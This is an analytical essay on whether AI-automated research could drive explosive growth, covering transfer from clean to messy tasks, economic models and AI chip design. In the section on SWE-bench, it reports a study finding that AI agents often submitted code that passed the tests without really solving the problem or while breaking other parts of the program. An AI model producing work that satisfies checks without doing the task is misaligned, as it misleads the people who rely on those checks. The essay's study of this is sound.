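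Trade makes this harder for the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, because eight times a 25% share would be 200%. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73% of world output.

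The leader would also have to do without its trading partners' products. No country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought's example is that America would have to rediscover everything known by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Even if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total output would still be ahead and could eventually outgrow the rest. It might prefer to end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

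Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. A country that is behind can use the leader's hard-won discoveries, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Rivals can also take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy. To stop this, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

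A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak them or to spy. The reader thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

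A country whose AI could only design would struggle to meet that condition. It would depend on foreign fabs, mines and machine makers, and an embargo would stop it from building what its AI had invented. The growth equation would not apply either, because Forethought assumes that machines also do the physical work.

The benefits of design would also spread. Forethought describes American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use German factories to make new robots. The robots would then be in Germany, and if several American companies were competing to sell the advice, German firms might keep most of the profit. Davidson and colleagues similarly expect an explosion involving all three loops (software, chip technology and chip production) to spread power across many countries and industries, whereas they expect a software explosion alone to concentrate it in one country or company.

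A single company would find it harder still to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, competing against $400 trillion of productive capital elsewhere. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest. Forethought called this unlikely but plausible, and later judged it more likely because it thought the company would probably have AI well beyond human level by then.

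A military lead might need much less production. Better software for attacking computer networks needs no new factory, and a country could put a better guidance system into missiles it already makes. Larger weapons programmes depend more on industry. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed around 125,000 people at its peak, most of them to build and run plants that made uranium and plutonium. But it cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what America spent on the war. A design-only AI could therefore give a country a military advantage out of proportion to its share of world output, if the country had competent people to build the weapons.

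### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people overrate research as a source of growth. Here R&D means organised research in every industry, not only in AI. The argument starts with labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Labour productivity grows mainly when workers get more or better equipment, or when the economy produces more from the same labour and equipment. Economists call the second kind of growth total factor productivity growth.

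The calculation for the United States since 1988 goes like this:

1. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year.
2. Total factor productivity accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of that.
3. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research paid for by private firms with about 0.2 points.
4. Fieldhouse and Mertens, two economists, estimate that public research accounts for about a quarter of total factor productivity growth, which adds another 0.2 points.
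5. Research therefore contributed about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly a fifth.

About half of the growth came from additional equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job, and firms learning from one another. American spending is consistent with this, since businesses and governments invest about $5 trillion a year in buildings and equipment, while private research costs about $1 trillion.

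If AI made research ten times as productive and nothing else changed, research's contribution to annual labour productivity growth would rise from 0.4 to 4 percentage points. Labour productivity would grow by about 5.5% a year and double roughly every 13 years. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They expect far more from automating work in general, because the economy spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour.

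The one-fifth figure probably understates the role of research, because the calculation treats equipment as a separate source of growth, while firms buy new machines partly because research has made better ones available. In a standard growth model where 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, each point of growth from better technology eventually becomes about 1.7 points (1 / 0.6) through the extra investment it leads to. Research would then account for about 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or just over a third, and most of the growth would still come from elsewhere.

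Past shares are also a weak guide to the effect of a sudden change in one input. Research has had a small share while human researchers were scarce and expensive. Design-only AI would increase research enormously, but the effect on output depends on how soon something else runs short. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which means that firms can replace one with the other only to a limited extent. If capital receives 40% of income, for example, unlimited free labour would raise output at most about 8.5 times. Nobody has a good estimate of how easily thinking can replace experiments in AI research, and Erdil and Barnett don't rule out that this is much easier than replacing capital with labour in manufacturing.

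### Whether AI could replace researchers and nobody else

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could master research without mastering most other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks, and the other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again many of the tasks required physical work or skilled use of computers over long periods. They therefore argue that by the time AI can do everything a scientist does, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

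If they are right, design-only AI can't fully automate hardware research, because that research includes laboratory work. Such AI could still be superhuman at the parts done on a computer.

Several people have replied that research will be automated early anyway. In the discussion under *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one reader argued, much as Paleka does, that companies will automate research first because artificial researchers could then automate everything else. AI research also tolerates mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for hundreds of failures, whereas a surgeon has to be right almost every time. Regulators also don't require a licensed human to do AI research.

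So far, events have supported this reply in the case of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have automated a growing part of their own research while people still do many ordinary jobs. But that research happens on computers. Someone developing a new battery or chipmaking process has to make samples and test them, so their work is much closer to the example of the medical scientist.

Erdil and Barnett point out that scientists have already automated a lot of research work, including calculation and some programming, without any explosion of progress. The same reader disputed the lesson they draw from this history, arguing that human limits remained throughout. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, can think hard for only several hours a day, and need almost three decades to become scientists. Removing those limits could have a much larger effect than any earlier tool did. This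 is a good reply for work that consists mostly of thinking, but it is weaker for experimental work in which even a tireless scientist would have to wait for samples.

Other readers objected that growth figures leave out what matters most about technology. One asked whether the authors wouldn't value curing all disease and ageing more than extra output. One author replied that the article doesn't rank technological progress below other kinds of value. It argues that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by much less than automating other labour, and that technology itself depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside the laboratory.

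That answer narrows the disagreement considerably. A cheap vaccine can save millions of lives while adding little to measured output, and the atomic bomb changed world politics while using a small part of the war budget. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about output, and Greenblatt could also be right that research alone can transform the world. But very rapid physical growth is growth in output, so Erdil and Barnett's argument applies to it directly.

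Erdil and Barnett also say little about the chip technology loop. They consider AI that improves its own software, then AI spread throughout the chip supply chain. Better chip designs made in existing fabs fall between the two. These designs could relieve the shortage of computing power that Erdil and Barnett expect to stop a software explosion, but only as fast as fabs could start making them.

### How the remaining steps limit the gain

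In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, offers a way to calculate how much the unautomated steps matter. He treats a research project as a large set of tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. The project's managers divide a fixed budget between machines and people to make the fastest progress.

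Jones uses a number, θ, to describe how far a very good result on one task can make up for a poor result on another. At θ = 1, the results add up, so a huge improvement in one task can raise the total without limit. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks limit the total. Jones mostly uses θ = −1. In a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found a value of about −1 in the typical field.

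Suppose machines now account for a share *s* of research spending, and AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines do. It also takes over some of the researchers' tasks, leaving people with a fraction *h* of what they do today. With θ = −1, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (*h* × (1 − *s*))²

The speedup is squared because automation helps in two ways. If a third of spending goes on machines and AI makes their work instantaneous, the project goes 1.5 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The managers can then spend the money they save on the remaining human tasks, which makes those go 1.5 times faster too, for a total speedup of 2.25 times.

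American and other rich-country data suggest that machines, buildings and materials make up about a third of research spending. With *s* at one third, Jones's model gives these ceilings:

| What AI does infinitely well | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| That, plus a quarter of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| That, plus half of researchers' tasks | 9 times |
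| That, plus nine-tenths of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

The first row is so low because research also uses microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and electricity, which more intelligence doesn't replace. Even that speed-up would matter over time. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, instead of about 15 times richer.

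80,000 Hours reports a Forethought estimate that automated scientists could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI does about half of researchers' current tasks, however capable it is. If AI did 60% of those tasks, it would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines to reach a tenfold speed-up, but if it did 80%, it would only have to be ten times as productive.

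Jones, an economist, points out that a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy millions of times faster. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly sped up one important step in drug design, but the later steps still take years.

The exact ceilings depend heavily on θ. If it is −0.5, the formula has a cube instead of a square, and automating half of researchers' tasks could speed up progress 27 times instead of 9. The estimate of −1 comes from differences between the people on research teams, so it may not describe how AI and laboratory equipment work together. Jones also expects the figures to differ between fields. Nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics or software design may be cognitive, while drug development and particle physics depend much more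 on experiments. Hardware research includes both kinds of work. Engineers can lay out and simulate a circuit on a computer, but they have to make a new material to find out how it wears.

Progress would also slow after an initial burst, because discoveries in chipmaking have become harder as the technology has advanced. And because the economy needs many products at once, a field where research stays slow can hold back the others. Ten times more progress in chips would bring far less than ten times more growth if progress in construction and electricity supply barely changed.

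However, the model holds the productivity of the remaining human work fixed, and hardware research can raise it. AI could design better test equipment, or a robot that prepares samples. Each new machine would either speed up some of the tasks left to people or take one over. Jones's ceiling therefore applies to a given division of work between people and machines, and good hardware research might keep changing that division.

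### Where the two cases part

Suppose an AI system designs a better robot hand in an afternoon, and technicians take six weeks to make the parts, assemble them and test the result. A more capable AI might avoid a few failed attempts, but each attempt would still take about six weeks. If the AI could use what it learned to build a robot that assembles and tests the next hand, the technicians would have less to do each time. In Jones's model, cutting the human share of tasks from a half to a tenth raises the ceiling from 9 to 225.

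Greenblatt expects AI researchers to automate the laboratory and factory work that research needs, since he counts developing the AI that operates robots as part of their job. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over ordinary work throughout the economy before it can fully do this physical work. Both sides think growth could become very fast once machines can do it. They disagree about whether AI that starts out good only at research can automate the physical work itself or must first learn it through years of wide use in ordinary jobs.

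## What experiments show about transfer from clean tasks to messy ones

No AI system has yet automated AI research and then tried to run a factory, so most of the evidence on whether such skills carry over comes from tasks done on computers. Some of these tasks are clean, meaning that the goal is clear and a program can quickly check the result. Others are messy, because somebody has to judge what counts as a good result or because the measurements can mislead. If skill at clean tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones even on a computer, it is unlikely to carry over to a chip factory, but success on messy computer tasks wouldn't guarantee success in a factory, which could be harder.

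### Whether scores rise together

An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

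Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind these correlations. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, coding, mathematics and common sense, so a model scores highly on it by being good at all of them.

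The second sum was much smaller, and only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce these scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a company that improves it gets better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies work on each of them because customers want them all. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models outstanding at mathematics.

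The correlations also partly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, not because one causes the other. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more computing power behind them and to beat older ones at almost everything. Epoch acknowledges this problem. It also filled in missing scores using scores from similar models, which may have made the common pattern look stronger.

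*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that benchmarks are more closely related than the usual way of reporting scores assumes. It also found that some test questions depend on one another in ways that the measured abilities don't explain, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Even a very strong common factor across these benchmarks would be little evidence about performance on messy work, because a program can score almost all of them.

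### Training on one subject and testing on another

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers test a model, train it further on one subject and test it again on others, so they know what the extra training contained.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other subjects.

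Because developers had trained those models in different ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on coding and one on subjects that need more background knowledge. Training on either mathematics or coding improved performance in the other, but didn't reliably help with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and coding.

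*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. A small model got better at mathematics after training on any of four subjects, but it hardly improved at logic or puzzles unless it trained on those. If mathematics scores rise after almost any training, a rise is weak evidence of general transfer. For automated AI research, the question is whether skills transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics and code to everything else, and these studies found less transfer that way.

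Transfer also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same training on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The table shows some of the models' scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
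|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Answering questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

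The largest gain may be overstated. Qwen had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so its score of 11.8% in conversation may reflect trouble giving answers in the expected form more than a lack of understanding.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their simplified mathematical model, training makes the AI keep the strategies that worked on the training problems and drop the rest. If the AI always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, then on a new problem

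success after training = (earlier chance of a strategy that training favours and that works here) / (earlier chance of any strategy that training favours)

Suppose a model facing a new kind of problem uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Suppose mathematics training then makes it stop using C and keep using A and B in the same ratio. If only B works on the new problem, the success rate rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. If only C works, the success rate falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another, depending on which strategies each task needs.

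Training may create new skills, or it may only make a model use its existing ones more often. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem in a reasoning task called BoxNet, mathematics training raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%. On the MATH500 test, that share fell from 97.8% to 96.6%. In a separate comparison, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could not use it.

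These experiments count against the simplest version of the transfer claim, that practice at clean tasks improves everything. They are weaker evidence against Greenblatt's version, which relies on much larger models and far more varied practice. The models here had at most 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and practised on a few kinds of problem. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also points out that earlier studies did not cover tasks with many steps well, which are most of what an AI system at work would do.

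*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes a little closer to his idea. It trained a model on mathematics in a way meant to teach it to find and use information for itself. The model's score rose by 1.7 percentage points on a test of searching for information and by 2.3 points, to 17.1%, on a test of learning from material supplied with the task. Versions trained with a fixed supply of information did worse than the original model on the search test. The training method can therefore affect transfer, but the gains here were small.

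### How much longer the clean tasks are

METR measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2025, it found that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly.

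We can convert a gap like this into a delay:

delay = log₂(ratio of the two horizons) × doubling time

If horizons double every four months, a 40-fold gap means a delay of about 21 months, and a 100-fold gap means about 27 months. If both trends continued, AI would reach today's software horizon in screen-based work about two years after reaching it in software. A domain that improves more slowly would fall further behind over time, and this calculation would not apply to it.

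METR also rated its own tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake was irreversible or the surroundings changed during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, but had improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that progress isn't limited to clean tasks. But none of METR's tasks had more than eight of the 16 kinds, and METR thought that writing a good research paper would.

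Greenblatt's estimates suggest a wider spread. Besides the 20-fold gap between easily checked software work and METR's tasks, he thought the horizon for randomly chosen work inside AI companies was only a half to a third of the horizon on METR's tasks. Multiplied together, these give a gap of about 40 to 60 times within work that is mostly software.

In the Redwood Research post, he explains that easy checking helps in two ways. A company can use the checks to train the model, and the model can use them while it works, by writing its own tests and correcting its program until it passes. A bad decision then wastes some time but doesn't ruin the project. He compares three kinds of tasks: those AI can check for itself, those only its developers can check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks AI loses more ability between the first and second kinds than between the second and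 third.

If he is right, part of the gap comes from a lack of feedback during the work rather than a lack of skill, and a better measuring instrument could help an AI system as much as further training.

Repeated correction also has limits. In March 2026 Greenblatt guessed that models' 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half of the time, was between a month and several years on easily checked software that needed few new ideas. He expected this to rise to years or decades by the end of the year, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. When he used AI agents for research on AI safety, they could do fairly straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, and he often made up for it by having the agents do a lot of extra, low-value work.

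His account comes from one experienced user who did not disclose the exact software projects, so nobody else can repeat the test. But it shows that AI can do a task that would take a person months and still make poor choices along the way.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real problems in public software projects. An agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In a study published in 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes that AI agents wrote for the benchmark between mid-2024 and late 2025.

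The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI's code changes that passed the tests. METR had already adjusted this figure because maintainers also reject some human-written code that earlier reviewers accepted. Some of the AI's changes were badly written or broke other parts of the program, and some did not really solve the problem.

A test score can therefore greatly overstate how useful the work is. But the agents had only one try, while a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and submit a better version, so METR did not claim to have found a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. The study would be better evidence about transfer if the agents could have responded to the comments, since learning from criticism is much of what a newcomer does in any job.

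### Open research questions

AI agents had more opportunity to respond to criticism in a study of AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public.

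The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to graphics processors and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like the ones they had started with themselves.

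The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ran small experiments, rejected six approaches within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. One reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

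AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they never started again with a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could provide the score that reinforcement learning needs, which would make messy research cleaner, at least for training. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good paper or would reject every paper.

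Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of their team, which includes Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool. That agent found better data but spent its whole budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

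In the study, skill at engineering did not bring good judgement about open questions, even within AI research. But if Greenblatt is right that AI could speed up research without much taste, companies could automate much of it and still have systems that lack the judgement a factory or company needs.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, repeatedly to see whether they would improve at an unfamiliar task. It found little evidence that they learned from experience. Kirgis and colleagues report that leading models did not improve even after 30 trials in which they could write down what they had learned. This is evidence against fast learning on the job in mid-2026 models, whatever skills they start with.

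### A simulator with missing physics

Factory engineers often rely on simulators that are slightly wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, presents a benchmark built around this problem. An AI agent has to measure how a plate of unknown material conducts, stores and loses heat. It gets the results of one heating experiment, can design four more, and can use a simulator to interpret them. For each property, it has to give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

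In some tasks, the simulator leaves out something important, such as a glued joint in the plate or the fact that the plate conducts heat better as it gets hotter. The simulator can still fit the measurements almost perfectly while giving wrong values for the plate's properties. In one such case, the best fit puts the conductivity 12% too low.

The scoring discourages false confidence:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

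Lower scores are better, and both terms use a logarithmic scale. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow range that misses the true value, such as 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66.

Weston and colleagues tested nine models on 93 tasks, three times each. Most models did well when the simulator was merely too coarse or when they could choose the right simulator from a list. The table covers the 38 tasks in which the simulator lacked real physics, and shows how often the true value fell inside the model's range. This should happen about 95% of the time.

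| Model | Default effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

Astra and Fable succeeded by designing experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, not by giving wider ranges. If conductivity changes with temperature, for example, a gentle experiment barely warms the plate, so the simple simulator is nearly right. Astra used gentle heating in 70% of these runs, compared with 8% for Opus at default effort. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, and Opus's was about 17%.

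Even when Opus identified the missing physics at default effort, its ranges contained the truth only 77% of the time. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy to the models moved their estimates closer to the truth, but it also narrowed their ranges, which still often missed it.

Longer thinking helped much more. At its highest setting, Opus wrote about 76,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run instead of 3,500, and its score became 23 times better. A model can therefore fail at a messy task by default even though it is able to do it. The retested older and open-weight models gained nothing from higher settings, so they lacked something besides time to think.

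The agents also had to predict the outcome of a hidden experiment. Astra and the current Claude models gave a range that contained the right answer every time, even in the tasks where most of these models got the material's properties wrong. A company that rewarded only good predictions in training would have missed these errors.

Clark, in *Import AI 482*, takes the strongest models' success as a sign that they are getting better at generalising. That is plausible, and the result is the best evidence here that models' judgement on messy tasks can improve. But the "real" plate is a more detailed simulation and a program scores the experiments, so this is still a containerised task that companies could use for training. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Astra or Fable had already been trained on similar tasks.

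### Why the same gap supports both sides

The same uncertainty affects most of the results from commercial models. When a model does well on a task that seems new, it may have transferred skill from other work, or its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar tasks. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual, but as Cotra pointed out, developers are secretive about training data, so it is hard to know what would be unusual.

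Failure is just as hard to interpret. Companies tend to train models on work that is valuable and easy to score. If a model is bad at insurance claims, that may be because skills don't transfer, or because they transfer only a little and no company has trained a model on insurance work yet. Benchmarks that leading models fail also attract more attention, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

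A shrinking gap doesn't establish whether skills transfer, either. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents managed their budgets badly. Clark has since described FrontierML, a benchmark in which agents spend money to train AI models for 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 45.4 points with $10 per task and by 58.8 points with $200, compared with 56 and 66.1 points for a human researcher. Newer models may have better general judgement about money, or Anthropic may have trained them on exercises with budgets. FrontierML's tasks also have clear scores, unlike the open research questions in the earlier study, so the improvement might be due more to the change of test than to the model.

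An AI company could separate these explanations by deciding at random what to train on. It would begin with a list of 20 messy fields that its models had seldom practised, which could include office work, a simulated business and a robot trial. It would then make three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy gets more ordinary text and no new practice tasks.
2. The second practises only on clean tasks in mathematics, coding and AI research.
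3. The third practises on clean tasks and on ten of the 20 fields, chosen by lot.

All three would use the same amount of computing power. Outside experts would write the test tasks after the training data was fixed, and would grade the answers without knowing which copy had produced them. The company would also have to search its earlier training data for similar tasks.

The main result would be how much of the benefit of direct practice a model can get from clean tasks alone:

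transfer share = (gain from clean practice alone) / (gain from clean practice plus practice in the field)

Suppose the first copy succeeds at 30% of the tasks in the ten chosen fields, the second at 42% and the third at 60%. The second copy's 12-point gain over the first is 40% of the third's 30-point gain, so the transfer share is 40%. A lottery picked the fields, so the company could not have favoured the ones where training was easy. The third copy's results in the ten fields it never practised would show whether varied messy practice transfers better than clean practice, which is close to Greenblatt's bet.

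The experts could then give every copy 50 more attempts at each kind of task and comment after each attempt. A copy that started badly but improved quickly would support the view that AI can learn on the job, even if the transfer share was low.

The company should repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. Reed's view would look much stronger if the transfer share stayed near zero as the models grew and they still learned slowly from comments, while a steady rise in the share would do the same for Greenblatt's. University researchers can already run small versions, as Hu and Cheng did with their colleagues, but only the leading companies have the models and training records to run the experiment at the scale that matters most.

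## Chip fabrication: what research speeds up and what it does not

Making a new chip starts with work that resembles programming and ends with months of waiting while machines process silicon. If the chip needs a new manufacturing process, engineers have to develop that too, and often build a fab for it. Less and less of the work can be done entirely in software as the chip moves from design to production, so chipmaking is a good case for judging how far skill at computer-based research could take an AI system.

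### Designing the chip

Designers first choose an architecture, meaning what the chip's parts do and how they connect. They then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how the circuits behave, and test it in simulation. Layout software turns the code into circuits, places them on the chip and draws the wires between them. Finally, the designers send the finished layout to the fab, a step called "tape-out".

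In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Testing the design often takes more than half of the budget, and engineers can't fix a faulty chip with a software update. The fab prints circuits using patterned plates called masks, and a set for the newest processes costs over $30 million.

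Three engineers at Verkor, a start-up that builds AI agents for chip design, gave an agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor, along with manuals and a reference simulator. In 12 hours, it produced complete layouts. The best ran at 1.48 GHz, a little short of the 1.6 GHz target, and performed about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. The agent found its mistakes by comparing its processor with the simulator. For example, when the processor ran an instruction that it should have skipped after a jump, the agent traced the fault to the logic for discarding such instructions.

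The agent sometimes made mistakes by treating circuit design like ordinary programming. Lines of ordinary code mostly run one after another, whereas the parts of a circuit work at the same time. The agent once assumed that code with fewer dependent lines would give a faster circuit, and found the mistake only after the design tools measured the delays. Verkor attributes such errors to the large amount of software in the models' training data. The agent's coding skill did carry over to hardware, but it also needed feedback from hardware tools to correct its mistakes.

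Nobody has manufactured this processor. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the layout uses an academic design kit that imitates a manufacturing process, and that Verkor checked the design only in simulation.

Some people in the industry also suspected that the models had seen similar processors in training. Verkor's follow-up makes that explanation less likely. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) had a newer agent design a circuit for TurboQuant, a way of compressing a language model's working memory that Google had announced weeks earlier. The agent took about 80 hours and laid out the design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A shortage of simulation servers limited the full test to a text of just 64 tokens. Verkor reported both results itself.

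People still make some of the main design choices. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested a processor, but a person set the goals and suggested the big changes, such as having the processor start several instructions at once.

### A chip that exists

The best evidence from a manufactured chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024.

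The work was fast by either figure, but AI was not the only reason. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, says such a chip usually takes 18 months to two years and notes that Broadcom saves time by reusing circuits from earlier projects.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, OpenAI also reported that AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic circuits beat the human-designed versions by 10%, 21% and 56%. The company said AI reduced the area of two larger computing units by 10% and 8%.

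OpenAI reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as the Nvidia systems it was compared with, based on each chip's official power rating. A better design can therefore bring a large gain without a new fab. However, people were responsible for the architecture, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from AI.

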